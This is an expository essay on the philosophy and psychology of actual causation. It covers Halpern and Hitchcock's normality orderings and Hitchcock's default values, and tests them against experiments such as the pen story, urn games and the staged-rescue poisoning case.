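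Livengood also asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbor who has agreed to water the flowers but whom everyone knows to be unreliable. Watering would be normal given her promise but not given her record, which raises the question of whether people could avoid responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock think that choosing the right ordering here takes both experiments and ethical argument. They suspect that she is just as much to blame morally, but that people will see her omission as less of a cause because they will assign part of the responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her.

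That may well be right, but the model has no variable for the homeowner's choice, so the hunch can't come from the ordering. In this model, the omission is a cause if the promise takes precedence over the neighbor's record, but not if her record takes precedence. If the modeler doesn't rank the two, the worlds are incomparable, and under the threshold her omission is again not a cause, as it would be in any unresolved conflict between norms.

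### An ordering for every verdict

The equations do not restrict how the two witnesses rank relative to the actual world. A modeler can place each witness above or below it independently, and so obtain any combination of verdicts on the weather and the neighbor.

| Weather's witness at least as normal as the actual world? | Neighbor's witness at least as normal? | Causes | A setting that would suggest this ordering |
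| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | both | a cool climate, and the neighbor promised to water |
| yes | no | the weather | a cool climate, and nobody asked her |
| no | yes | the omission | a desert town, and she promised |
| no | no | neither | a desert town, and nobody asked her |

The same method works on other models. Suppose the plain definition lists single events as causes, and someone wants to keep some of them and strike out the rest. A suitable ordering exists whenever each cause to be kept has a witness that is not also a witness for any cause to be struck out. The ordering places those witnesses above the actual world and all other worlds below it.

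This condition sometimes fails. In the dry forest, the lightning and the match have the same single witness, so no ordering can make only one of them a cause of the fire. But when each cause has its own witness, as with the flowers, a modeler can choose an ordering that fits any verdict on them. If the modeler chooses it after hearing what people say about the flowers, the ordering's agreement with their judgments is no evidence for the theory, because another ordering would have fit the opposite answer equally well.

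Nappo accuses defenders of normality of reverse-engineering the ordering from the verdict. In one of his examples, an automatic switch sends a train along a mountain track or a sea track, each with a 50% chance, and the sea track is blocked. The switch happens to send the train through the mountains, and it reaches its destination. Most people would say that the switch's position was a cause of the arrival. The ordering gives this verdict only if the world in which the switch points to the sea is at least as normal as the actual one. Nappo sees no reason to think so except that it gives the right answer. He adds that trains normally arrive, which would make the actual world more normal.

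The case is weaker than he thinks. Equal chances are a good reason to treat the two positions as equally normal, and anyone could give that reason before asking about causes. The train's failure to arrive doesn't make the other world less normal either, because Halpern and Hitchcock count the ordinary consequences of typical events as typical, and one would expect a train that takes a blocked track not to arrive.

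A variation is harder to answer. A train traveling at 250 km/h meets a red light that it would have missed at 225. Its speed seems to be a cause of its stopping, but nothing in the story makes one speed as normal as the other. The speed is a cause if we call the two worlds tied, but not if we call them incomparable. Halpern relied on a tie for the six votes that won an election, while he and Hitchcock relied on incomparability for the antidote. When a story gives no reason to prefer either option, a modeler can choose whichever gives the verdict they want.

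Nappo's strongest example reverses the tracks, so that the mountain track is blocked and the switch sends the train that way. Engineers activate a security system that removes the block just in time, and the train arrives. It is unclear whether activating the system is normal, since it may be rare but is also part of their job. Suppose, though, that the engineers distrust their daily reports and activate the system every day as a precaution. Activating it is then typical by any standard, so the world in which they don't is less normal than the actual one, and the threshold implies that they did not cause the train to arrive. But they surely prevented an accident on the day the track was blocked.

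This case is like the neighbor's kept promise, and grading without a threshold helps here too, because the activation remains a cause even though its witness is abnormal. Nappo argues more broadly that if causal judgments depended on what is normal, they should change when we call the engineers' precaution routine, and they don't. That is his own judgment about one case, and experiments have found that norms do change people's answers in other cases.

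### What an ordering cannot do

As in the antidote example, no ordering can make a single event a cause if it fails the plain definition, because the normality threshold, as *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) restates it, only rules out witnesses.

Joint causes are an exception because of the minimality condition AC3. Under the plain definition, "hot weather and no watering" is not a cause of the flowers' death, since each part is a cause by itself. If a normality ordering disqualifies both parts as causes, AC3 no longer rules out the pair.

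Suppose the neighbor spends every summer at the coast and every spring at home, where she waters all the gardens on the street. The season, which is exogenous, determines both H and W. A cool spring with watering, (0, 1, 0), is as normal as a hot summer without it, (1, 0, 1). Cool weather without watering and hot weather with it are both unusual, so the witnesses for the weather alone and for the omission alone are less normal than the actual world, and neither the weather nor the omission is a cause by itself. But changing both variables at once gives (0, 1, 0), which passes the threshold, so the pair is now a cause although it was not one before.

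This ordering depends on which values occur together, so comparing worlds variable by variable, as in the guideline for the coffee story, would not produce it. Under that kind of comparison, changing both variables leaves the world at least as normal only if each change would do so by itself.

Even without an ordering, a joint cause can have parts that are not causes. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins if A votes for her or if two optical scanners both record B's vote. A has access to the scanners and will set both to 0 if A doesn't vote for the candidate. In fact, A and B both vote for her. Under the contingency that A does not vote for her, the candidate wins if an intervention sets both scanners to 1. Setting only one to 1 is not enough, because A has set the other to 0. The two readings together are therefore a cause of the victory, but neither is a cause alone.

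An ordering can also restrict the choice of variables. Halpern's 2014 paper considers adding variables to a model without changing how each original variable responds to any intervention on the other original variables. Halpern shows that the added detail need not settle whether something is a cause.

Suppose A = 1 and B = 1 are unrelated events, and we add a variable X that is normally 1, with B being 0 if A and X are both 0. A = 1 is now a cause of B = 1, with a witness in which X is 0. Adding another variable can make A = 1 no longer a cause, adding one more can make it a cause again, and this can continue forever.

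A normality ordering stops this alternation if, as Halpern assumes, a world is never at least as normal as the actual one when a new variable in it departs from the value its equation gives in the actual context. Halpern proves that adding variables then cannot turn a single event that is not a cause into one, so a lawyer could no longer add far-fetched variables until the event she wants to blame becomes a cause. A joint candidate can still become a cause, but it cannot go from cause to non-cause and back again.

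Halpern admits that the assumption is strong, because it makes the actual context the standard of normality for the new variables. Many ordinary witnesses would violate a similar rule for the old variables. For instance, to show that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, we imagine that neither she nor Billy throws. This departs from the equations in that context, but it hardly seems abnormal.

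### The framework reply

Halpern and Hitchcock anticipated both the charge of fitting and a related charge, that actual causation becomes subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent, and vague if it depends on what is normal. They accept all five descriptions but deny that any of them is an objection. They argue that the causal structure the equations represent is objective. Two people who disagree about the neighbor still agree that watering would have saved the flowers. Actual causation is a more specialized notion that people use after the event to assign responsibility, and Halpern and Hitchcock think it is the wrong place to look for objectivity.

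They also report two explanations of why people might want such a notion. Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue that judgments of actual causation help people identify good targets for corrective action. If the flowers died because someone broke a promise, the homeowner can find a more reliable neighbor, but she can't do much about the summer. Tania Lombrozo suggests that these judgments help people identify dependence that carries over to other situations, which would be a reason to look for what makes a difference in normal circumstances.

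The opposing view goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that we have no right to single out one of them. Lewis and Hall likewise treat the choice of one cause from many as a matter of what is worth mentioning. Halpern and Hitchcock think the disagreement is only about whether the factors behind that choice are part of the concept of actual causation.

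Mill's view seems right for the flowers. His followers can say that the weather and the omission are equally causes and that norms explain which of them we mention. The antidote case is harder for them because, if they accept the usual model and the plain definition, they have to say that the antidote caused Victim to survive and that we merely don't mention it.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply to the objection about fitting that they offer a framework for representing causal judgments, and leave it to psychologists and philosophers to find out which norms do and should affect those judgments. They do not think every choice of ordering is equally acceptable. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm must defend her assumptions about what is normal, and her opponent can attack them. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* calls this "rational critique" and says it can appeal to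 norms of frequency, morality, policy, proper function and law. Halpern and Hitchcock also allow appeals to a system's initial state, which would suit those who want no values in their account of causation.

They also say that a norm can help us judge what caused what only if we can tell whether someone broke it without first making that judgment. The neighbor's promise to water the flowers passes this test, since we can check whether she watered them. A promise not to cause the flowers any harm would fail, because we would have to know whether her omission caused their death before we could say whether she had kept it.

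This is a good answer to the charge when the relevant norms agree and the modeler states them in advance. In a cool town where the neighbor has promised to help and has always done so, her promise and her record both make watering normal, so the framework predicts that people will call her omission a cause. That prediction could be wrong. The four orderings for the philosophers could not fail in this way, because Halpern and Hitchcock started from each position and found an ordering that yields its verdict. This shows that the framework can express the disagreement, but it is no evidence that the philosophers disagree because they differ about what is normal.

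The reply is weakest when two of the permitted considerations conflict. Suppose the neighbor promised to water the flowers. The promise makes watering normal, so her omission is a cause. But if the default is how things stood before the heat began, when nobody was watering, then watering departs from the default and her omission is not a cause. We can apply either consideration without first deciding what killed the flowers. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* does not assume that such considerations always single out one correct ordering, and the framework has no rule for choosing between these two. Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer, who would do without normality altogether, complain that it comes close to a free parameter, and they are right about cases like this one.

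## Who took the last pens: predictions tested on people

The normality orderings for the flowers came after the verdicts they were supposed to explain. Experimenters can reverse that sequence by telling people which norm applies before asking them what caused an outcome. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, used a story about a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. Both groups usually take them, although the receptionist keeps emailing the professors about the rule. One Monday morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

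Each participant rated either the claim that the professor caused the problem or the claim that the assistant did, on a scale from −3 (complete disagreement) to 3 (complete agreement). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

### What the best-witness rule predicts

Let PT be 1 if the professor takes a pen, AT be 1 if the assistant does, and PO be 1 if the receptionist has a problem. The pens run out only if both of them take one, so PO = min(PT, AT), as in the wet forest example.

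| PT | AT | PO | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | actual world |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | witness for the professor |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | witness for the assistant |

The professor breaks the rule in the assistant's witness, but nobody breaks it in the professor's. The two worlds are otherwise equally typical, since each contains one person who leaves the pens alone when people in that position usually take them. The professor's witness is therefore more normal, so grading causes by their best witnesses predicts a higher rating for the professor.

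The threshold does less well here. Professors usually take pens, so a world in which this professor doesn't is more normal than the actual world by the rule but less normal by frequency. Unless one of these standards takes precedence, the threshold rules out the professor as a cause, as it did the unreliable neighbor, but participants clearly judged the professor to be a cause.

We can keep the threshold if we rank the rule above frequency, and some independent evidence supports that ranking. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes an experiment by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby in which professors always took pens and assistants never did. People still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

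Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, repeated the original experiment with a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. They also tried a version in which professors may take pens. Halpern and Hitchcock report these averages:

| | Professor | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professors may not take pens | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Professors may take pens | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The gap in the top row is statistically significant but less than half the size of the original, and people were now neutral about the professor on average. The assistant does the same thing in both versions, yet her rating rose between the rows by about as much as the professor's fell.

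Halpern and Hitchcock's account predicts both changes because it ranks causes relative to each other. The professor ranks above the assistant when professors are forbidden to take pens, but the two rank equally once professors are allowed to. The account predicts only the direction of these changes, because a normality ordering doesn't measure how much more normal one possibility is than another.

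Another experiment, by Fiery Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, bears on the problem of disagreement. Icard and colleagues report that people with opposing moral views about abortion and euthanasia also gave opposing causal judgments about those who performed them. This is better evidence than the four orderings for the flowers, because the participants' moral views were not inferred from their causal judgments.

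### When either action is enough

Now suppose that only one pen was left to spare, so that either person taking a pen would have been enough to cause the problem. The equation becomes PO = max(PT, AT), as in the dry forest. Like the lightning and the match, the professor and the assistant share a single witness, so the best-witness rule predicts a tie regardless of the department's policy.

Icard and colleagues tested this structure with other stories. In one, Suzy and Billy enter a room with a motion detector. In the joint version, the detector goes off only if it detects more than one person, and in the alternative version one person is enough. Suzy always does what she should, while Billy either follows the rules or breaks them. The other stories involve a collapsing bridge, deleted computer data and a car that needs a battery.

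In the first experiment, 480 people recruited online each read one version of one story and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. Excluding those who misremembered the rules or the causal structure left 426 answers. The second experiment replaced rule-breaking with improbable events, such as an unlikely roll of the dice, and 370 of another 480 answers remained after exclusions.

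| | Joint: abnormal | Joint: normal | Alternative: abnormal | Alternative: normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking a rule | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Being improbable | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

When the outcome needed both events, people rated the abnormal one higher than the same event when it was normal. When either event was enough, they rated the abnormal one lower. All four differences are statistically significant.

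These comparisons are between groups who read different versions, whereas the tie is between two candidates in one story. But an earlier experiment by Jonathan Kominsky and others asked about Suzy, and in the alternative version her rating did not depend on whether Billy broke a rule. If Billy's rating falls and Suzy's does not change, people are not treating the two as tied.

No normality ordering can fix this, because the rule grades a candidate cause only by a world in which the effect is absent. It does not account for how reliably the candidate would bring the effect about.

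### Necessity and sufficiency

The measure that Icard and colleagues propose gives credit for both. The strength of a candidate cause C is

(chance that C is absent) × (necessity of C) + (chance that C is present) × (sufficiency of C)

In these two-cause stories, necessity is 1 if removing C while keeping the other event as it actually was would have prevented the outcome, and 0 if not. Sufficiency is the probability that the outcome occurs if one makes C happen and lets the other event vary.

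One can think of the formula as a procedure in which someone imagines the situation many times, sometimes with C and sometimes without it. When C is absent, they check whether its absence prevents the outcome, and when C is present, they check whether it produces the outcome. The strength is the share of checks that succeed. The "chance" of C is therefore how readily people imagine C, which Icard and colleagues take to depend on what usually happens and what ought to happen. Their experiments don't test whether people follow this procedure.

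For the pens, let the chance be 0.2 for the professor and 0.8 for the assistant. These numbers are only illustrative.

| | Professor | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both needed | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
| Either is enough | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |

In the joint version, each person's taking a pen is fully necessary but only partly sufficient, so the measure is higher for the action that people more easily imagine not happening. In the alternative version, each action is fully sufficient but not necessary, so the measure is higher for the action that people more easily imagine happening.

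The sizes of the changes depend on the chances one assigns. If professors may take pens and their chance also rises to 0.8, both strengths in the joint version become 0.84. The assistant's gain is then four times the professor's loss, whereas the two changes were about equal in the replication. Setting the assistant's chance to 0.5 throughout would make them equal. But for any chances strictly between 0 and 1, making an event less normal raises its strength in the joint version and lowers it in the alternative one. Icard and colleagues had built the measure to fit three known effects, including the professor's higher rating. The lower rating in the alternative version was a new prediction that could have failed.

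### Games of chance with more causes

With only two causes, other measures can do equally well. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge a candidate cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those cases. The imagined cases are biased toward what actually happened, because people keep each independent variable's actual value with some probability s and otherwise draw a value according to how likely it is.

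If we set s to 0 and use the same chances for the pens, the correlation in the joint version is about 0.87 for the professor and 0.22 for the assistant. In the alternative version, the two numbers swap. So we can't use the pens to decide which measure is right, and Quillien and Lucas found that both fit older experiments well.

They therefore devised games with more causes. A player draws one ball from each of several urns and wins by drawing enough colored balls. Participants rate from 1 to 9 to what extent the player won because of each colored draw. The table gives the results of three games in which every draw was colored, and each account's predictions. The predictions in the last column come from applying Halpern and Hitchcock's rule to these games.

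| Game | Average ratings | Necessity and sufficiency | Correlation | Best witness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four urns, three colored balls win | unlikely draws 6.45, likely draws 5.35 | likely draws higher | unlikely draws higher | unlikely draws higher |
| Three urns, two colored balls win | 5% draw 5.52, 50% draw 6.52, 95% draw 5.12 | 95% draw highest | 50% draw highest | 5% and 50% draws tie, above the 95% draw |
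| One orange and two purple urns, orange plus at least one purple wins | orange 7.44, likely purple 6.17, unlikely purple 4.11 | same order as the ratings | same order as the ratings | the two purple draws tie |

In the first game, two urns have a 10% chance of giving a colored ball and two have a 90% chance. The player has one more colored ball than needed to win, so no single draw is necessary for the win. The measure of Icard and colleagues then reduces to the chance of a draw times its sufficiency, which is about 0.08 for an unlikely draw and 0.15 for a likely one. But the 37 participants preferred the unlikely draws.

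The best-witness rule correctly predicts people's judgments in this game. We can make the win depend on one unlikely draw by supposing that the other unlikely urn gave a black ball too, which is what usually happens. Making the win depend on a likely draw requires us to suppose that an urn that nearly always gives a colored ball gave a black one.

Icard and colleagues left open which other events to hold fixed when testing necessity in more complicated cases. They could borrow a contingency from the HP definition and suppose that another draw failed. Each of the four draws would then be necessary, and the unlikely ones would have greater causal strength. But the same contingency would make each event necessary in the alternative version of the pens story. Both events would then have a strength of 1, and the measure would no longer yield the reversal it correctly predicted.

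In the second game, the rule is only partly right. It predicts equal ratings for the 5% and 50% draws because they share a best witness, in which the 5% and 50% urns both give black balls and only the 95% urn gives a colored one. But participants rated the 50% draw a full point higher.

The purple draws are a harder case for the rule. Each affects the outcome only if the other fails, so they share a witness in which both draws come up black instead of purple. Yet people rated the likely draw two points higher than the unlikely one. The result matches the one for Suzy and Billy, but here the same people rated both candidates in the same story. The measure of Icard and colleagues fit the ratings in this experiment slightly better than the correlation measure did.

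The prediction from necessity and sufficiency did worse in a pinball game. A flipper at the top sends the ball to the right, where another flipper sends it into a bucket, and the player wins. When a flipper on the left would also have sent the ball into a bucket, the top flipper's direction was not necessary for the win. Necessity and sufficiency then predict a lower rating when that direction was improbable. The average ratings were 4.96 when it was improbable and 4.94 when probable, so the reversal does not appear in every case where a cause was unnecessary. Overall, the correlation measure predicted ratings better in these experiments, though not in every one.

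Its success also does not extend to everything people say about causes. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D. The students then made 56 judgments each, some about what would have happened otherwise and some about what caused the hormone levels in particular mice. All the models compared used correlation to judge causes, but they differed in their accounts of how people imagine the alternatives. A model that ignored what had happened in each mouse fit worst, and none of the models predicted the full range of answers. The comparison did not include Icard and colleagues' measure.

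### Do the ratings track blame?

The pen case involves blame, unlike the colored-ball case, because the professor did something wrong. Sytsma and colleagues argue that when ordinary people say an agent caused something, they are usually saying who is responsible for it. On this view, the professor gets a higher rating because people think the professor is more at fault and use "caused" to say so, not because they imagine more normal worlds.

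The two explanations differ over how usual behavior affects judgments about who caused the problem. Sytsma and colleagues expected that how often other professors or assistants take pens would make no difference, because "everybody does it" is a poor excuse. They expected a person's own habits to count against him, as they would against a habitual jaywalker who finally causes an accident. Both predictions held. Among 151 people who read versions of the story with different group habits, those habits had no significant effect on causal ratings. In other versions, people were more likely to say that a character caused the problem if he habitually took pens. They even gave a higher causal rating to an assistant who took pens habitually and with permission than to a professor who did so rarely and without permission.

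This finding is hard to reconcile with any ordering that counts a person's usual behavior as normal. If someone always takes a pen, a world in which he doesn't is less normal, so his witness is worse and his causal rating should fall. Readers of the story might have assumed that a habitual taker had removed several pens by the time the receptionist needed one, so Sytsma and colleagues removed the delay, and the effect remained. In a final study with 760 people and 16 versions, individual habits again affected ratings, but group habits did not. The results also cast some doubt on Halpern and Hitchcock's hunch that the unreliable neighbor's record makes her less of a cause, though her case involves an omission, and people may judge omissions differently.

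The reversal is the main evidence against explaining all the ratings by blame. When either person is enough to set off the motion detector, people rate Billy as less of a cause if he should not have been in the room. For blame to explain this, breaking the rule would have to make him less blameworthy, which would be strange. The same pattern appears in the experiment on improbable events, where there is little to blame anyone for.

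Still, blame may explain part of the results. In the joint version of the car battery story, which has a good outcome, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less than it did in the other stories. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result, and accept that this reluctance could operate alongside the process their measure describes.

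## A staged rescue: default values and typical dependence

In most of the stories so far, a modeler could rank worlds by how typical each event was on its own. That method fails for two poisoning stories that Hitchcock discussed in 2007. They have the same equations, but most people judge them differently. The difference lies in how one person's action depends on another's.

### Two poisonings with the same equations

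An assassin poisons a victim's drink, and the victim dies. If she had not poisoned it, a backup would have. The assassin surely caused the death, but her act fails the but-for test because the victim would have died anyway.

In the other story, a bodyguard wants a promotion, and a colleague helps him stage a rescue. The bodyguard puts a harmless antidote in the victim's coffee, and the colleague then adds a poison that the antidote neutralizes. The colleague doesn't want to hurt anyone and would not have added the poison without the antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and lives.

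Hitchcock reports, without giving figures, that many people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, some affirm it, and many have no clear view. Those who deny it have a good reason, since the coffee contained poison only because the antidote was already there.

| | Backup assassin | Staged rescue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1 if | the assassin poisons the drink | the bodyguard adds the antidote |
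| Second variable | B = 1 if the backup poisons the drink | P = 1 if the colleague adds the poison |
| Outcome | D = 1 if the victim dies | VS = 1 if the victim survives |
| Equations | B = 1 − A, D = max(A, B) | P = A, VS = max(A, 1 − P) |
| Actual values | A = 1, B = 0, D = 1 | A = 1, P = 1, VS = 1 |

We can replace P with N = 1 − P, which is 1 when nobody adds poison. The staged rescue then has the equations N = 1 − A and VS = max(A, N), with the actual values A = 1, N = 0 and VS = 1. These are the equations and values of the other story, with N in place of B and VS in place of D.

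The HP definition must therefore treat the two stories alike, and it counts both the assassin's poisoning and the antidote as causes. For the assassin, we hold B at 0, so that the backup does nothing even if the assassin doesn't act. The witness is A = 0, B = 0, D = 0. For the antidote, we hold P at 1, so that the poison goes in even without the antidote. The witness is A = 0, P = 1, VS = 0. Both contingencies keep a variable at its actual value, so Halpern's modified definition of 2015 gives the same verdicts. Adding variables for the hits ruled out Billy's throw as a cause, but adding a variable for the chemical reaction would not rule out this antidote, because it did neutralize some poison.

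Hitchcock's own theory, from 2001, counts X as a cause of Y if Y depends on X along some path when we hold every variable off that path at its actual value. This theory also counts the antidote as a cause, so he named the story "Counterexample to Hitchcock."

### A default value for each variable

Hitchcock's 2007 solution gives each variable a default value, the one we would expect if we knew of no interfering cause. All its other values are deviant. States that persist by themselves are defaults. In Newtonian physics, a body's default is to keep its velocity, since only a force can change it. A living person's default is to stay alive, and Lazarus's default, before Jesus raised him, was to stay dead. A physiologist who knows how much work it takes to stay alive might choose a different default, but Hitchcock relies on folk theories because he wants to explain ordinary judgments.

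Hitchcock's rule of thumb for human actions is that anything requiring voluntary movement is deviant and keeping still is the default. Adding poison and adding an antidote are therefore both deviant, whatever the motive. Some processes, such as normal digestion, are also defaults. Hitchcock uses this to explain why we say that the poison killed the victim, rather than the digestion that carried it into his blood.

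The theory uses these values to decide when we can trust the but-for test. It needs four definitions, in which a variable's parents are the endogenous variables on the right-hand side of its equation:

- The *Principle of Sufficient Reason* holds for a variable if it takes a default value whenever all its parents do. A variable without parents satisfies it trivially.
- The *causal network* connecting X to Y contains X, Y and every variable on a path of dependence from X to Y.
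- A network is *self-contained* if each variable that has parents in the network takes a default value whenever all of those parents do, while any parents outside the network keep their actual values.
- If the network connecting X to Y is self-contained, then X = x is a cause of Y = y if and only if Y counterfactually depends on X.

The principle takes its name from Leibniz, who held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. Hitchcock restricts the idea to deviant values and does not require every model to satisfy it. If a variable becomes deviant while all its parents are at their defaults, we need to look for an explanation outside the network. The but-for test may then mislead us, because something else is interfering with the connection between X and Y.

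In the backup assassin's story, the network connecting A to D contains all three variables. If A takes its default value of 0, the backup acts, so B takes the deviant value 1. The network is therefore not self-contained, so the failed but-for test does not show that the assassin didn't cause the death. To show that she did, we need another definition, such as the HP definition.

In the staged rescue, the network connecting A to VS also contains all three variables. If A is 0, then P is 0, which is its default. If A and P are both 0, the victim survives, which is also the default. The network is therefore self-contained, and the but-for test is decisive. The victim would still have survived without the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause.

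The renaming that makes the equations match does not make the defaults match:

| Actual value in the matched models | Backup assassin | Staged rescue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1 | poison added: deviant | antidote added: deviant |
| B = 0 or N = 0 | backup does nothing: default | poison added: deviant |
| D = 1 or VS = 1 | victim dies: deviant | victim survives: default |

Hitchcock also explains informally that the threat in a genuine rescue is independent of whatever counters it, whereas in the staged rescue the antidote brought about the threat it countered.

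### What the rule decides and what it leaves open

There are four possible results, depending on whether the network is self-contained and whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause.

| | The outcome depends on the candidate | The outcome does not depend on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-contained | a cause, such as poisoning by an assassin with no backup | not a cause, such as the antidote in the staged rescue |
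| Not self-contained | no verdict, as when a bodyguard withholds the antidote from someone already poisoned | consult another definition, as for the assassin with a backup |

Hitchcock calls the case at the bottom left parasitic dependence. The victim's death depends on the bodyguard's omission only because someone else has poisoned him. Hitchcock doesn't decide whether this is causation, since people disagree about it. The same category includes a genuine rescue, in which an assassin has independently poisoned the coffee and a bodyguard's antidote saves the victim. The rule therefore leaves open whether the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival.

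The rule does settle the earlier case of an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned. The network contains only the antidote and the victim's survival. The poison is outside the network, so it keeps its actual value and stays out of the coffee. The victim survives with or without the antidote, so the network is self-contained and the antidote is not a cause of survival. This verdict doesn't depend on whether assassins typically poison people, whereas the verdict from the normality ordering does.

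The default values also help when a bodyguard adds an antidote in response to a poisoning. The poisoning caused him to add the antidote, and the antidote kept the victim alive, but hardly anyone would say that the poisoning kept the victim alive. Under the HP definition, the poisoning is not a cause of survival if the model has variables only for the poisoning, the antidote and death. But if we add a variable for the presence of poison in the coffee, we can hold it at 1 while removing the assassin's act. The bodyguard then adds no antidote and the victim dies, so the poisoning counts as a cause of survival. Hitchcock notes that his 2001 theory has the same problem. Under the 2007 rule, the poisoning is not a cause in either model, since both networks are self-contained and the victim would have survived without the poisoning.

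The rule does worse when two bodyguards each put a full dose of antidote in coffee that really is poisoned. If we take away either dose, the other still saves the victim. Each dose's network is therefore self-contained, and neither dose counts as a cause of survival. Hitchcock replies that people are less inclined to see causation here than when two assassins each add a lethal dose of poison. He also argues that the first dose neutralized the poison, and that a model with variables for the state of the coffee after each dose would rule out only the later dose as a cause. This second reply doesn't help if both doses go in at the same moment.

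Halpern objects that giving each variable a fixed default ignores context. Treating Billy is normal for the doctor responsible for him but not for the other 99 doctors in the hospital. Hitchcock has a partial answer, because he lets one variable's default depend on another's value. Suppose a fast poison kills someone by one o'clock and a slow poison would have killed him by two. Since he is dead at one, the default is that he is still dead at two. The slow poison's network is then self-contained, so under the rule the slow poison did not cause him to be dead at two. But Hitchcock uses such defaults only for states that persist, and a doctor's duty to treat a patient is not such a state.

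### Ranking the ways of depending

In 2008, Halpern questioned whether the antidote caused the colleague to add the poison. He thought it only created circumstances in which the colleague was willing to do so. He preferred to represent this with a normality statement that the colleague does not normally add poison if there is no antidote. Poison without the antidote is then less normal than poison with it, so the witness fails the threshold and the antidote is not a cause. If the colleague were a typical assassin, the ordering would be reversed and the antidote would be a cause.

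The second verdict is also right, because the rescue would then be real. But if the normality statement replaces the equation P = A, the poison no longer depends on the antidote, and the equations imply that the victim would have died without the antidote, which is false in the story.

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the equation. They first consider ranking the values of A and P separately, with 0 as the typical value of each. The actual world and the witness both contain poison, but the witness lacks the antidote, so it is more normal than the actual world. The antidote therefore wrongly counts as a cause.

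They trace the mistake to treating P as if it were independent of A. Since the equation P = A determines the poison from the antidote, they rank the ways in which P might depend on A:

| | When the colleague adds poison | P if A = 0 | P if A = 1 | His intentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| most typical | never | 0 | 0 | benign |
| less typical | only after the antidote | 0 | 1 | deceitful |
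| least typical | always | 1 | 1 | murderous |

A world only lists values, but we can check which of these patterns it fits. The witness, with poison and no antidote, fits only the bottom row. The actual world, with both, also fits the middle row, which describes how the colleague really behaves. The witness is thus more typical in lacking the antidote but less typical in how the poison got there. The two worlds are incomparable, and the antidote is not a cause. (The witness also fits a fourth pattern, in which the colleague adds poison only if there is no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock leave this out, but it describes a murderer who doesn't waste poison, so it would hardly rank higher.)

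In the backup assassin example, they take 0 to be typical for both A and B, since poisoning people is wrong and rare. The witness, in which nobody poisons the drink, is more normal than the actual world, so the assassin remains a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock generally assume that variables typically obey their equations, but they acknowledge that their treatment of both stories makes an exception to this assumption. The assumption would be enough for the staged rescue, because the witness violates P = A. But the assassin's witness violates B = 1 − A in the same way, so it too would be incomparable with the actual world, and the assassin would not be a cause of the death.

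### A variable for intentions

Halpern and Hitchcock show that one can avoid the exception by adding a variable, I, for the colleague's intentions. It is 0 if they are benign, 1 if they are deceitful and 2 if they are murderous. The equations become:

P = f(A, I)
VS = max(A, 1 − P)

Here f(A, I) is 0 if I = 0, A if I = 1, and 1 if I = 2. Higher values of I are less typical, and P's equation can now typically hold. A ranking of the values of I has replaced the ranking of dependences.

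In the actual world, I, A, P and VS are all 1. Halpern and Hitchcock name two best witnesses for the antidote as a cause. In one, I stays at 1 and poison enters the coffee without the antidote, which violates the equation for P. In the other, I is 2, so P obeys its equation but the colleague is a murderer. Both worlds are more typical than the actual world in lacking the antidote, but each is less typical in another respect, so neither is at least as normal as the actual world.

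They overlook a third witness, in which I is 0 but there is poison in the coffee anyway. By their guideline, it is more normal than the first witness, because the intentions are better and P violates its equation in both. But P's violation makes it incomparable with the actual world, so their verdict does not change.

A similar variable works for the backup assassin. Let R be 1 if the backup is ready to act, so that B = (1 − A) × R. The assassin's act now has a witness in which she does nothing, the backup isn't ready and the victim lives. This world obeys the equations for B and D, and its values of A and R are both more typical than the actual ones, so her act is a cause without any exception to the general assumption.

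If we leave out benign intentions, the two enlarged models are isomorphic again, with an unready backup corresponding to a murderous colleague. We can therefore show that the assassin made a difference by imagining one fewer would-be killer. Showing that the antidote made a difference requires imagining one more, or supposing that the poison got there in some other abnormal way.

Hitchcock's defaults and this ordering thus rely on different facts about the same story. His rule depends on whether the antidote's network could produce a deviant outcome from default values, and the colleague's motives matter only through the equation for P. The ordering also requires judging which motives are normal.

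Adding variables can sometimes solve a problem without any ordering, and Halpern handles four published counterexamples to the HP definition this way. The staged rescue still needs an ordering after we add the intentions variable, because we can still hold P at 1 and make survival depend on the antidote. The variable makes that ordering easier to justify.

Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that whenever a variable typically violates its equation, one can add variables and reproduce the same normality ordering with equations that typically hold. An obvious method would be to add, for each variable, a second one whose values are all the ways the first could depend on its parents. They offer no proof of the conjecture, and they warn that the added variables need not correspond to anything real. The colleague's intentions and the backup's readiness are real, though, and a lawyer could look for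 evidence of either.

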